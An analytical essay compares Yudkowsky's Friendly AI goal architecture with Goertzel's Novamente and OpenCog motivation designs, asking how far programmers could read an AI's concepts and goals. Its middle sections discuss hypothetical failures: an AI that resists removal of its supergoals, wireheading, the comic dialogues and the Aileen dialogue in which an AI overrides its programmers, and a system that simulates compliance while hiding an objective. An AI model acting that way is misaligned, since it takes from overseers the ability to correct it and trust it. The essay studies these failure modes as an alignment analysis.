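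He had already made this argument in LOGI, against semantic networks, which represent knowledge as named items joined by labelled relations. If the items were randomly renamed, he wrote, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". A program with a symbol for "hamburger" might recognise the typed word, but could not recognise a hamburger by sight or smell.

This may be too strong for a large network. Yudkowsky allowed that a Martian who read a big enough table of sums could work out that it was about arithmetic, because its regularities are real. He denied that semantic networks contain enough structure for this, but that seems to be a matter of degree. A network with millions of links, some of them to sensory data, would give a reader much more to go on than two linked words, which reveal almost nothing.

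Novamente borrowed from semantic networks, so the criticism partly applies to it. In the statement that New York is a megalopolis, the inheritance link would pass McDermott's test, because the inference agents would apply the same probability formulas to it under any name, and a programmer could work out its function from those formulas. The nodes for "New York" and "megalopolis" would pass only if they had many other links, preferably to something the system had perceived. In the gene work, Novamente had measurements of how active each gene was, but all its other information about CUP1 came from databases that people had written.

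### Four grades of binding

Yudkowsky's answer to the naming problem was to ask what a concept enables the system to do. He distinguished four grades of "binding" between a model and reality, each a harder test than the one before. A billiards AI could in principle reach all four:

- **Sensory binding:** something in the system corresponds to something in the world, as when the kernel for "red" matches red balls. This is weak evidence by itself, because the correspondence may exist mostly in the programmer's mind.
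- **Predictive binding:** the system uses its model to predict correctly what it will observe. It learns that a ball is red and correctly expects a large one.
- **Decisive binding:** the system predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the best one for its goals. It needs a large ball, so it goes to the red one.
- **Manipulative binding:** the system describes a result it wants and invents a series of actions that brings it about. It works out a sequence of shots that leaves a gigantic ball in a chosen spot.

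Decisive and manipulative binding differ in how many actions the system has to consider. In decisive binding, the system might have twenty possible actions, so it can simulate each one. In manipulative binding, there are too many to try. A shot, for example, can have any angle and any force, so the system has to work backward from the desired result to a shot that would produce it. An AI that regularly succeeds at this is unlikely to be doing so by luck.

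This is a good answer to McDermott. If G0025 allows a robot to find hamburgers, choose between them and cook them, it is a concept of hamburgers whatever its label. However, the four grades do not tell a programmer exactly which concept the AI has. The 20-millisecond concept would produce correct predictions and successful choices as long as every ball took the same time to process. It would fail when the AI met balls that took longer, and the programmers might not have tested any. An AI's concept of "human" could go wrong in the same way, by matching something that had accompanied humans throughout its training instead of humans themselves.

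### How much a programmer could have read

A programmer could have read LOGI's simplest concepts almost completely. She could have opened the kernel for "red", seen its centre and spread, and calculated how well any colour fit. She could probably also have looked at what the AI was imagining. Yudkowsky suggested that the lowest level of an early AI's senses should use essentially the same data format as the simulated world, so software that draws the simulated world's billiard balls could be adapted to draw the ones the AI imagined.

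Each of these pictures would have shown one example of a concept without showing the concept's boundaries. An AI with the 20-millisecond concept might well imagine five balls, just like an AI that had learned "five".

More complex concepts would have taken more work to read, because each might have several kernels, a set of remembered examples and a procedure like the one for "five", whose steps use other learned concepts. Yudkowsky also expected the AI to learn how its concepts relate by using them, not by comparing their kernels, so a programmer could not have found those relations by reading the kernels. The concepts he worked through in detail were mostly colours, sizes and small numbers. He gave no kernel for anything like "harm", so nobody can say how readable such a concept would have been.

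In Novamente's gene work, a person could understand a category by following its ConceptNode's links, although the system produced its patterns in a formal language and an expert had to put them into words. If Novamente had learned from a simulated world, many of those links would have led to unlabelled fragments of perception and small learned programs instead of named genes.

Those programs would also have been hard to read because Novamente stored them without variables. A person would write "X is the owner of Y if and only if Y is a possession of X". Novamente's version equates "owner of" with "possession of" plus an operator that swaps the order of the two things. The software then doesn't have to keep track of variables, but a rule with many such operators would be difficult for a person to follow.

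A concept that existed only as a map would have been the hardest to read, because a programmer would have had no node to start from. After detecting the map, she would probably have learned most about it by showing the system different things and recording which ones activated the map, as neuroscientists do with brains.

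## Goals as explicit statements in Yudkowsky's designs

Yudkowsky wrote little in LOGI about what an AI should want. He assumed that the AI's designers would supply some moral content, and explained how that content would turn into actions. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for the rest, which describes how an AI could hold a goal, doubt it and correct it. A programmer who inspected such a system would have found a statement of its goal, but the AI was supposed to keep revising that statement.

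### Desirability as a prediction

In LOGI, the supergoal takes the form of a description of events or states of the world. The value an event has in itself is its intrinsic utility. To find the event's total utility, the AI adds the value of whatever it expects to follow:

total utility of E = U(E) + Σ P(F given E) × U(F)

Here U is intrinsic utility, and the sum runs over every later event F that E might lead to, directly or indirectly. Harmful events have negative utility. Yudkowsky usually distrusted such tidy definitions, but he defended this one because it produces more complicated behaviour than it seems to.

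An illustration with invented numbers shows how. An AI is considering an action that has no value in itself. The action has a probability of 0.8 of reaching some state B, and B has a probability of 0.5 of leading to an outcome worth 10. The action also has a probability of 0.2 of causing a side effect worth −3. Its total utility is

0.8 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × (−3) = 4 − 0.6 = 3.4

If the AI then learns that B never leads to the outcome when this particular action brings B about, the total falls to −0.6 and B is no longer desirable. Yudkowsky wanted an event's desirability to be the same thing as the prediction that it leads to something valuable, so the desirability disappears along with the prediction, and nobody has to delete a goal called "reach B".

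The AI also has to compare acting with not acting, because an action adds nothing if the outcome would happen anyway. In one example in *Creating Friendly AI*, an event A is worth 23.75 if it happens and 8.94 if it doesn't, so bringing it about gains 14.81. Something with an 83 percent chance of leading to A is then worth 12.29, all else being equal.

An AI can often make predictions from a reliable correlation, but to plan well it has to know what causes what. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, whose goal is to make a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes come before loud noises, and it knows that it can make a flash with the monitor. It is 80 percent confident that flashes cause noises, and expects them to work 95 percent of the time if they do. A noise has a utility of 100 and making a flash has a utility of −1, so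 the expected utility of flashing the monitor is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75. The AI flashes the monitor and no noise follows, so by Bayes' theorem its confidence falls to about 17 percent. After another failure its confidence falls to about 1 percent, and the expected utility of flashing the monitor becomes negative.

An AI whose desires spread by association would instead come to like flashes themselves, because they accompany noises. It would keep flashing the monitor whether or not a noise followed.

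Human drives have some of this stubbornness. Most of the human goal system evolved before people could reason about consequences, so behaviour that helped people reproduce became something they wanted for itself. Sex evolved as a means of having children, but people want it even when they don't expect children from it, which is why, as Yudkowsky noted, they use contraception. He also thought that nobody could locate the supergoals at one level of the human mind. They might be a person's stated philosophy, her emotions, or pain and pleasure.

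Yudkowsky argued that an AI could stay curious without a stubborn drive if it knew in advance that curiosity usually leads nowhere but occasionally produces something enormously valuable. Without either, it might give up after a few failures and discover very little. Suppose its programmers tell it that one attempt in a thousand produces a major discovery, and it is 98 percent confident that this is true. After 1,694 failures in a row it would still be 90 percent confident, and its confidence would fall to 1 percent only after 8,483. Such an AI could look as curious as a person, but a programmer could look up the reason for its curiosity.

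### Friendliness as the only supergoal

*Creating Friendly AI* applies this scheme to a whole mind. Friendliness is the only supergoal, and the AI wants everything else, including its own improvement, only because it predicts that these things will lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky called this a "cleanly causal goal system". It contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions, because a subgoal is just a belief that something will help achieve a supergoal.

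The programmers might want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself instead of helping the people around it. They could make self-improvement a second supergoal and give it more weight than Friendliness, but Yudkowsky considered this a mistake. He thought the programmers should ask why they want the AI to improve, realise that a more capable Friendly AI could do people more good later, and give the AI that reason. Friendliness would then never have to overrule self-improvement, because the AI would have no reason to pursue any self-improvement that did not serve Friendliness.

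Yudkowsky based the content of the supergoal on what he called volition-based Friendliness, under which the AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to do something about them when it sees them, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. He also summarized this as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant the summary for human readers and did not expect a young AI to understand it.

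If a system worked this way, it would have causal visibility by design. Every action would have a chain of predictions leading to Friendliness, and an action without one would be a fault. Goertzel doubted that this arrangement would survive repeated self-modification, but it was an ideal even before any self-modification. Yudkowsky wrote that the neat picture "must be messed up considerably before a functioning mind can be built". A real AI would lack the computing power to trace every choice back to its supergoal, so it would use rules of thumb to suggest plans locally. It would also take some precautions even when they looked pointless, like a traveller who always leaves for the airport half an hour early. The information that a subgoal no longer serves its purpose might also take time to spread through the system.

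Yudkowsky expected the AI to treat the clean version as correct and its own shortcuts as approximations to it. Lapses would then become rarer as the AI grew more competent. But a programmer could not have assumed that the supergoal fully explained what the AI was doing at any given moment.

### Programmers' statements as evidence

Typing "X is Friendly" into this AI would not put X into its goal. The AI would receive the words as sensory data, like a picture from a camera, and ask how likely the programmer would have been to type them if they were false. Yudkowsky worked through a case in which the AI starts out 90 percent confident that X is Friendly. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds, divided by whether X is Friendly and by what the programmer says:

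| The programmer's remark | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Resulting probability that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One remark from the programmer nearly settles the question, even when it contradicts what the AI believed, mainly because the AI thinks the programmer would hardly ever make that remark if it were false. Silence also counts slightly in favour of X, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a problem. Yudkowsky made up the numbers, and was not sure that an AI should use exact probabilities.

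The method works only if the programmers are honest, including about their own doubts. If they label many statements 99 percent certain and one in five turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to treat "99%" as 80 percent. Programmers who exaggerate their certainty to make the AI keep an important rule would therefore only teach it to trust their statements less.

The reasoning is also circular, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. A young AI trusts its programmers because they have told it that they are trustworthy. It can test this by checking their other statements, but if it has an independent reason to doubt them, their reassurance cannot remove that doubt. If it reads about human nature and decides there is at least a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers are badly overconfident about everything, their word alone can never make it more than 99.8 percent sure of anything. A deliberate lie would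 do more damage, because an AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic would have to suspect everything they had given it, including its source code.

### A supergoal that can be wrong

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to remove one. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two of the three things it now values, so it stops them. It needs no instinct for self-preservation to reach that decision.

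Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with short comic dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. One AI refuses to revise its goal because a revision would mean fewer copies. Another, built to keep the programmer satisfied with its goals, offers to rewire his brain until he is. A better design understands that its goal should be what a sane programmer would want and agrees to change, but it has already transformed the American Midwest. The best one remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before, reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm, and asks the programmer before acting.

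Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics". The AI treats its current supergoal as an estimate of something outside itself, much as it treats its idea of the sky as an estimate of the real sky. A self-modifying AI could edit its concept of the sky to make it green, but it should understand that the real sky would stay the same colour. He compared three ways in which an AI might represent what it is trying to do:

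- **"Achieve whatever concept G0025 contains."** The AI can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. Yudkowsky called this a wireheading error.
- **"Achieve this description: fulfil requests, do not violate people's wishes, and so on."** The AI has no reason to replace the description, but it will also resist programmers who find a mistake in it.
- **"Achieve Friendliness, which this description approximates."** The AI has no reason to tamper with the description and does have a reason to accept corrections, because they tell it more about what it is after.

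Under the last of these, the AI includes its uncertainty about the goal in its calculations. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. This makes no difference to most choices, because the doubt applies equally to every option. It matters when an action would cut the AI off from its programmers. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI must choose between two accounts of Friendliness, and has a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50 percent chance if it does not. The AI therefore has a reason to preserve its ability to ask, even though it does not know what the answer will be.

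According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, an AI would need this structure once it could resist changes to its supergoals or think of protecting them from all changes. Before then, programmers could edit the goal without the AI's cooperation.

To confirm that an AI had external reference semantics, a programmer would have had to find out what the AI did with the probability attached to its goal, since the presence of the number was not enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system with several supergoals of adjustable strength could behave like one with uncertain supergoals, and that calling the strength a probability does not make it one. If the AI merely lets certain signals adjust the numbers, its real goal may be the signals.

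### The reasons behind a goal

An AI that learns about Friendliness from its programmers will eventually look for the source of their knowledge. Yudkowsky's provisional answer was that moral conclusions come from a network of causes he called "shapers". A shaper may be an explicit principle, such as the equality of persons, or a habit of thought, such as expecting a reason for every exception.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a woman who wants an AI to give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames end in "p". Most listeners would reject this at once because they see no reason for it. If she says she would be unhappy living among such people as equals, they will answer that everyone counts equally. If she then says that these people are responsible for 90 percent of all mime performances, she has at least conceded that unequal treatment needs a relevant difference, and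 she has made a factual claim that an AI could check.

An AI that learned the shapers could guess what its programmers would say about new cases and correct what they had said about old ones. If a programmer approved of something because of a sound principle and a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, correct the belief and reach a different conclusion. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want to prevent accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that learned only one faction's verdict would have no way to correct it, but if it also learned the reason for the verdict, it could check the accident figures.

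Yudkowsky called a goal or principle an "anchor" if the AI does not fully know what caused its programmers to hold it. For example, a programmer might say that an action is wrong without being sure she knows every reason why. If the one argument she gives turns out to be bad, the AI does not drop the objection. It assumes there may be a good reason it has not found and looks for one, perhaps by questioning her. Yudkowsky warned programmers against marking every important rule as an anchor out of nervousness, because the AI would correctly conclude that they had done so because they were nervous, and would give the marks less weight.

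This would have made the AI's goals easier to understand, because a programmer could have looked up the reasons for them as well as their wording. But Yudkowsky considered moral philosophy one of the most sophisticated subjects, and would not have been surprised if a young AI's guesses about its programmers' reasons were useless. So for a long time, the reason attached to many of its goals would have been that the programmers had said so.

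### Errors in the design itself

Shapers let an AI correct the content of its supergoal, but the fault might be in the machinery that handles supergoals. Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics" to handle that case. The AI treats its whole goal system, including the code, as the result of a chain of causes that starts with its programmers' intentions and passes through their keystrokes. If something has interfered with that chain, the AI tries to restore what the programmers would otherwise have produced.

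In the simplest case, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and corrects the typo, and the AI learns to distinguish what she meant from what she typed. It can later apply the same distinction to a faulty line of code, and eventually to a goal system that does what its programmers wrote but not what they intended. Ideally, if they decided that causal validity semantics was itself a mistake, the AI would understand and replace it.

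The theory is weakest at explaining where the chain of valid causes starts. Yudkowsky began from the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its causes. There were no valid causes before life began, so the rule, taken strictly, leaves nothing valid, including itself. He proposed that the goal system as a whole should judge each of its parts and rest on traits that nearly all humans share. He expected that if an AI combined the preferences of all humanity, selfish ones would cancel out, because each favours a different person, and altruistic ones would reinforce one another. He compared the result to a laser beam, but this analogy gives a programmer no method for combining the preferences. He admitted to being "still slightly shaky" on part of the argument and called his overall conclusion very tentative.

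### The dialogue with Aileen

A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky (2002) answered a reader's questions in a mailing-list post, *Re*. He included an imaginary conversation that he thought he should have put in the book. In it, a programmer talks to an AI called Aileen about the dialogues in which an AI sets out to copy the programmer across the universe.

The programmer points out that in each story the programmer ends up horrified, while the AI is built so that it cannot see what is missing. Aileen should therefore take horror as a sign that somebody made a mistake in building the AI. The programmer adds that preventing horror is not the goal, because selfish programmers might be horrified that their AI had become altruistic and would not make them kings of the world, and the AI would then be right. When Aileen asks what separates the two cases, the programmer answers that the selfish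 programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas the programmers in the stories would still think the AI was wrong.

The programmer then tells Aileen that, as a practical rule, it should assume the programmers are right in such a conflict, even if that seems impossible, while it is no more intelligent than a human. It can probably recover later if it wrongly goes along with them, but not if it wrongly refuses.

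Aileen replies that it can store the rule but doubts that it could follow it. In a real conflict, it would still conclude from its basic reasoning that it was right, and that conclusion would override the rule. The programmer suggests that it assign every statement some chance of being false. Aileen tries this and reports that it helps only a little, because being uncertain about everything gives it no particular reason to side with the programmers. The programmer then points out that all its reasoning about its purpose depends on what the programmers intended, and that if it has found a real mistake of theirs, it will probably still be able to see it after cooperating for a while. Aileen can work with this argument, and concludes from it that if the programmers ever contradict what they taught it about recognising mistakes, just to get it to agree with them, they are more likely to be the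 ones in the wrong.

In this exchange, a programmer questions the AI and discovers a defect in its goal system before the defect does any harm. She learns of it only because Aileen can describe its own reasoning accurately and does so honestly. An AI that mistakenly believed it would follow the rule would have given her a reassuring answer. The dialogue is fiction, and Yudkowsky warned readers not to take it literally. He wrote that anyone having such a conversation would probably be in serious trouble, because an AI that intelligent should have learned these things long before.

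Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that he felt "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable, meaning that the AI should be able to recognise as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong. This covers only the failures he could imagine. It also assumes that the part of the AI that recognises errors is working, which he could not test because he had no running system.

### What a programmer would have read

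Yudkowsky sketched the goals of a simple commercial AI that analyses data for customers. It values efficiency because efficiency helps it fulfil users' requests, and it fulfils requests because it is 98 percent confident that doing so leads to Friendliness. The remaining 2 percent leaves room for exceptions. If a satisfied user presses a button to say that the AI has fulfilled his request, and the programmers then type that the AI has been unFriendly, the AI would look for a difference between this case and its successes. In Yudkowsky's example, it might try the rule that fulfilling requests from Saddam Hussein leads to unFriendliness.

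A programmer who read this system would have found its current best estimate of its goal, the confidence assigned to that estimate, and the reasons for it. She could also have seen which of her remarks supported a rule and which exceptions the AI had added. An AI with more understanding would have assigned different levels of confidence to different parts of its account of Friendliness and identified some questions it could not yet answer.

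The book's diagrams show goals as labelled boxes, but Yudkowsky wrote that a box might stand for "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences", so the AI's actual goals would have looked less tidy. He added that the diagrams resemble the AI's thoughts only as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. Yudkowsky (2000) had gone further in *Re*, an earlier mailing-list post, which described a design with no low-level "goal" objects. He thought that a system with such rigid objects could easily be dangerous. The AI would instead act on its beliefs about its goals, and it would hold those beliefs in the same form as its other thoughts.

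This makes component visibility harder to achieve than the phrase "goal system" suggests, because a programmer would have had to find the beliefs about goals among all the others and understand the learned concepts in them. At first she would have recognised much of what she found, because she and her colleagues had typed it in. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to outgrow those statements by testing them against its experience, filling in the concepts behind them, and eventually understanding each one well enough to have thought of it without help.

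The AI's goal was therefore supposed to move away from what its programmers had written. Yudkowsky wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a programmer found an unfamiliar goal in such a system, it might have been a malfunction or the AI's correction of one of her mistakes. She could have followed the reasons for the goal to try to find out which, but she would have judged them by the same understanding of Friendliness that the AI might have been right to correct.

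## Goals as nodes in Novamente's network

Goertzel and Pennachin gave Novamente several goals and stored each in its own Atom. Unlike Yudkowsky, they did not make every goal depend on a single supergoal. Goals would compete for attention with each other and with everything else in the network. A programmer could have found the goals quickly, but it would have been harder to work out how much they influenced the system.

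### Feelings and goals as sensors

Two types of Atom handled motivation. A FeelingNode was an internal sensor for some aspect of the system's overall state, such as how much memory was free or how much the system had learned lately. A GoalNode measured a condition, narrow or broad, that the system should try to bring about. Programmers would supply a few basic feelings and goals, and the system would build more complicated ones over time.

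One FeelingNode, Satisfaction, summarised what the programmers had initially decided to treat as desirable. A GoalNode named MaximizeSatisfaction referred to this FeelingNode, and Goertzel and Pennachin placed the goal at the centre of the motivational system.

Novamente's designers warned that the Satisfaction node was only part of what would satisfy the system. They compared the node to the chemical signals that produce pleasure in the brain. A person's satisfaction also involves expectations about the future and guesses about how other people will feel, and it changes between childhood, puberty and maturity. In Novamente, the equivalent would be a whole map of Atoms. The Satisfaction node would be strongly linked to the rest of this map, so activating it would probably make the system "happy", but they did not guarantee this. A programmer who opened the node would have seen what her team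 had initially defined as desirable, but she would have had to identify the map to learn what the system had since come to find satisfying.

Some goals might have had no node. In Goertzel and Pennachin's theory of the mind, a system can hold a goal implicitly, and they thought such goals were easier to define over a period of time than at a single moment. To find them, an inspector would probably have had to watch the system run rather than just read a printout of its memory.

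### From a goal to an action

A GoalNode would affect behaviour mostly by directing the system's attention. When it became important, some of its importance would spread to related Atoms, and the inference agents would spend more time on knowledge relevant to the goal. Another agent would evolve small programs, called schemata, that were predicted to satisfy the goal, and another would run them. Atoms that had helped to achieve a goal would get more attention in future. The agents that learned and ran schemata were among those not yet built in 2007, so the whole sequence had never run.

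Goals were meant to explain only part of what the system did. Goertzel and Pennachin expected two main forces to govern a mind: goal-oriented behaviour and "spontaneous self-organization". Novamente would form associations and follow up patterns even when no goal called for it.

### A node for Friendliness

In early 2002, Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to explain how Novamente's goals worked. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, a mailing-list post of 8 March, answered with a rough draft of a passage for a book about the design. It describes a GoalNode named MaximizeFriendliness, whose content he considered very close to Yudkowsky's Friendliness. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals with this one at the top, but he thought programmers could produce much the same effect by adjusting the system's settings. They would do two things:

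- constantly pump activation into the MaximizeFriendliness node;
- encourage the system to form inheritance links from its other goals to that node.

The activation would keep Friendliness near the centre of the system's attention, and the links would lead the system to keep trying to represent its other goals as subgoals of Friendliness. Goertzel expected the result to approximate Yudkowsky's hierarchy, but he doubted that Friendliness would keep its meaning as the system rewrote itself.

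Yudkowsky wanted subgoals to depend entirely on predictions. Under the approximation they would not have, because a GoalNode in Novamente has its own attention value. It could be active before the system linked it to Friendliness and stay active if the link later weakened.

An inheritance link also does not predict a goal's effects. A link from "answer questions" to MaximizeFriendliness would record that answering questions is usually a case of being Friendly, but not that it causes anything good. A goal could have a strong link even if it only tended to accompany Friendly behaviour, as lightning accompanies thunder in Yudkowsky's example of the flashing monitor.

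### Calculating how Friendly a goal is

Novamente could infer a link between a goal and Friendliness from other links. Suppose A is the goal of answering visitors' questions, B is the goal of helping visitors, and C is MaximizeFriendliness. If the system already has links from A to B and from B to C, it can use them to infer how strongly A inherits from C.

In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin said that their formula for this step followed simply from elementary probability theory. They later developed Novamente's inference system into Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), and Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard PLN version:

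s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

Here s_AB, the strength of the link from A to B, is the estimated probability that a case of A is also a case of B. The term s_B is the probability that a case picked at random from the relevant context belongs to B, and s_C is the same probability for C.

Take s_AB = 0.9, s_BC = 0.8, s_B = 0.2 and s_C = 0.3. Nine answers in ten help the visitor, and eight in ten cases of help are Friendly, so answers that help and are Friendly make up 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of all answers. The rest of the formula deals with the one answer in ten that does not help. Friendly help accounts for 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all cases, which leaves 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 that are Friendly without being help. Cases that are not help make up 0.8 of the total, so the chance that one of them is Friendly is 0.14/0.8 = 0.175. The full calculation is

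s_AC = 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.7375, or about 0.74

The system would therefore rate an answer as Friendly with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.3 for a case picked at random.

This calculation assumes that once the system knows whether something is help, knowing that it is also an answer adds no information about whether it is Friendly. Goertzel admitted that the assumption is crude. If answers make up only 4 percent of all cases, they could all be Friendly or all be unFriendly without changing any of the four numbers in the formula, so the system would still calculate 0.74 even if most visitors were asking how to pick locks.

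Goertzel also gives an alternative formula, which treats concepts as spheres in a space of features:

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC / min(1, s_AB + s_BC)

With the same inputs, this gives 0.72. The two results are close, but neither formula uses evidence about whether the answers themselves were Friendly. Longer chains of goals would add more risk. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) devotes a chapter to how inference formulas magnify errors.

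A programmer who found the 0.74 would know how strongly the system classified answering questions under Friendliness, and she could look up the two links behind the figure. She would not know how much attention the goal was getting or whether the link was the reason. If the strength fell to 0.1, the goal might stay active because of attention from elsewhere. She would also have to find out what the network classified as Friendly, since the formula works the same way whatever C stands for.

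### Values to program and values to teach

Two months after the mailing-list post, Goertzel (2002) published an essay on AI morality that argued against putting Friendliness at the top of an AI's goals. He proposed that a mind's values form a "dual network", which combines a hierarchy with a web of associations that runs across it. In the hierarchy, more abstract values sit above more specific ones, and the part of the mind that handles an abstract value has considerable control over the parts that handle its special cases. Basic and derived values influence each other, so basic values gain some of their strength from the values derived from them.

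In Yudkowsky's design, more general values derive from being good to humans, which is a fairly specific value. Goertzel thought the order should be reversed. He expected a self-modifying AI to eventually rearrange its values into a dual network, and wanted it to start with values already arranged that way. He acknowledged that the dual network was only a hypothesis, supported by an intuitive reading of evidence from several fields.

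Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AI to have into Easy and Hard ones. The Easy values were abstract enough to define mathematically: creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, preserving old patterns that had proved useful, and keeping itself healthy. The Hard values involved life and happiness. A new AI would have no concept of either, and he did not think anyone could write one for it. People can recognise a happy face partly because evolution gave them special circuits for faces, and Novamente had nothing comparable.

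Programmers would therefore wire the Easy values into a PleasureNode, whose satisfaction would rise whenever the system created a new pattern, for example. The system's simplest goal was to increase this satisfaction. Goertzel suspected that an AI could in theory do without a basic value of looking after itself, because it could work out that it needed to stay healthy to do any good, but his team had found that early prototypes needed it. A young system has to treat using up all its memory as bad from the start, before it can reason about the effect on others.

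For the Hard values, Goertzel considered waiting until the system had formed a concept of human happiness and then linking that concept to the PleasureNode by hand. He thought this would probably fail. Programmers would have trouble finding the concept because it would be spread across many nodes and links, and the new link might change the concept.

He preferred to train the system. Teachers would directly increase its pleasure when it was among living things or happy people, and after enough repetitions, it should come to value them. This would also require good cameras and microphones and the ability to interpret what they picked up, work that his team had put off for at least a couple of years.

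Yudkowsky's account of wireheading reveals a weakness in this training. A system that wants its PleasureNode satisfied could learn to value happy people, whatever makes the teachers press the button, or the button itself. All three would look alike during the lessons, and Goertzel's essay offers no test for telling them apart.

### Comparison with an explicit supergoal

Individual goals were probably easier to find in Novamente than in the design from *Creating Friendly AI*. A programmer could have printed Novamente's table of Atoms and picked out every GoalNode by its type. In the other design, a subgoal was just a belief that something would serve Friendliness, so she would have had to pick the subgoals out from the AI's other beliefs. But her list for Novamente would have left out goals that existed only in maps or in the system's habits.

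The Easy values would have been unusually clear. A programmer could read a formula that measures new patterns and know exactly what it measures, which she could not do with Yudkowsky's description of Friendliness. But values this abstract give very little guidance on conduct. Goertzel pointed out that nearly all humans value human life and still disagree about capital punishment. He also thought an AI could become superhumanly intelligent and devote itself to mathematics and weather data without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy.

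The contents of the Hard values would have been much less clear. The programmers could have recorded when they rewarded the system, but not what it had concluded from the rewards. Yudkowsky's AI would at least have stored its programmers' explanations and how confident it was in them.

The two designs differ most in causal visibility. An action with no connection to Friendliness would have been a fault in Yudkowsky's ideal design, but it could have been normal in Novamente. It might have come from another goal or from the system's spontaneous activity, so a programmer could not have treated the missing connection as a warning.

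### Paying for actions

In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel described a later version of Novamente that would have made the causes of an action easier to trace. The system keeps its top-level goals in a Supergoal Pool and gives each a budget of the currency used to allocate attention. Goals with bigger budgets have more influence. These goals also receive a separate currency, used to allocate memory, so that the system doesn't forget them.

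A supergoal does not hand its money directly to its subgoals. It promises to pay them, and they collect only when they need to. If either of two subgoals would be enough, the supergoal can promise its whole budget to both, and the first to claim the money gets it. If it needs both, they have to share. In Goertzel's example, the system has learned that playing fetch requires getting the ball and delivering it. If "play fetch" has 10 units, the two subgoals can claim any amounts that satisfy

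get ball + deliver ball ≤ 10

The system then chooses a procedure by weighing how likely each one is to achieve the goal against how much effort it will take. Each step turns some of the promised money into real money to pay for running, and the procedure returns what is left when it finishes.

This version defines a subgoal by a predictive link, so B is a subgoal of A if achieving B may help to achieve A. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a subgoal than an inheritance link is. This version also requires an index showing which goals each active procedure is meant to serve. A programmer could have looked up why the robot was fetching a ball and followed the promises back to a supergoal. The index would not have shown whether the predictions behind the promises were right, or what the supergoal meant to the system. When Goertzel wrote the paper, his team had built only an incomplete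 prototype of this economy.

OpenCog kept the same basic arrangement. Iklé and colleagues described its goals as specific nodes and its actions as stored procedures. In their description, probabilistic links record how useful each procedure is for each goal.

### Needs instead of supergoals

Later work on OpenCog used ideas from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory, which explains behaviour by needs and emotions. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues turned part of the theory into a computational model and used it to control a virtual robot in a game world.

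*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapted this approach to AI systems that talk to people. The agent it describes has needs such as competence, affiliation and legitimacy, which covers ethical and safety limits. The agent tries to keep the satisfaction of each need within an acceptable range rather than maximise it, so it would not nurture someone indefinitely. Two "overgoals" rank above the ordinary goals: individuation, which favours stability and safety limits, and transcendence, which favours exploration and growth. Friendliness is not an overgoal, although nurturing and legitimacy partly overlap with it.

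In one example, a student arrives in distress. The agent's need to nurture rises sharply, and the system produces a readout of its state, "concern". It then chooses empathising from a list of labelled actions, before guiding the student through a breathing exercise. A programmer could read the needs, the readout and the action's label, and so would not have to guess the motive from the agent's words.

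Even so, the readable numbers might not work as a programmer expects. The agent scores an action by adding up a term for each goal:

term = weight × geometric mean of the reasons for × product of (1 − each objection)

Mikeda and Goertzel wrote that this gives strong objections "veto-like force". In the formula, however, an objection cancels only the term it belongs to. Suppose that helpfulness and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. An action that scores 0.9 on helpfulness and meets a total objection on legitimacy gets 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. A harmless alternative that scores 0.4 on both gets 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the agent prefers the action that the objection was supposed to block. To prevent this, the designers would have to enter the objection under every goal.

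Mikeda and Goertzel presented a design, not a complete working system. They wanted motivation to exist as "inspectable control structure", but conceded that a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective. To address this, they proposed keeping records of the system's internal states and actions for people to audit. The design also uses a language model to help propose actions, and those records would not show why the model proposed some actions and not others.

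## Whether goals would survive self-modification

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both wanted their systems to rewrite their own code, perhaps hundreds of times. A programmer could have read either system's goals when she first started it, but that knowledge would stay useful only if the goals kept their meaning or changed in ways she would approve of. The two men disagreed in 2001 and 2002 about whether this would happen, and neither had a system that could settle the question.

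### How an AI would come to rewrite itself

LOGI ends with an account of seed AI. Yudkowsky argued that people would have to build a working mind before it could improve itself, because a program with no intelligence has nothing to improve itself with. He expected that mind to be a poor programmer. It would begin by improving small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that its programmers had given it.

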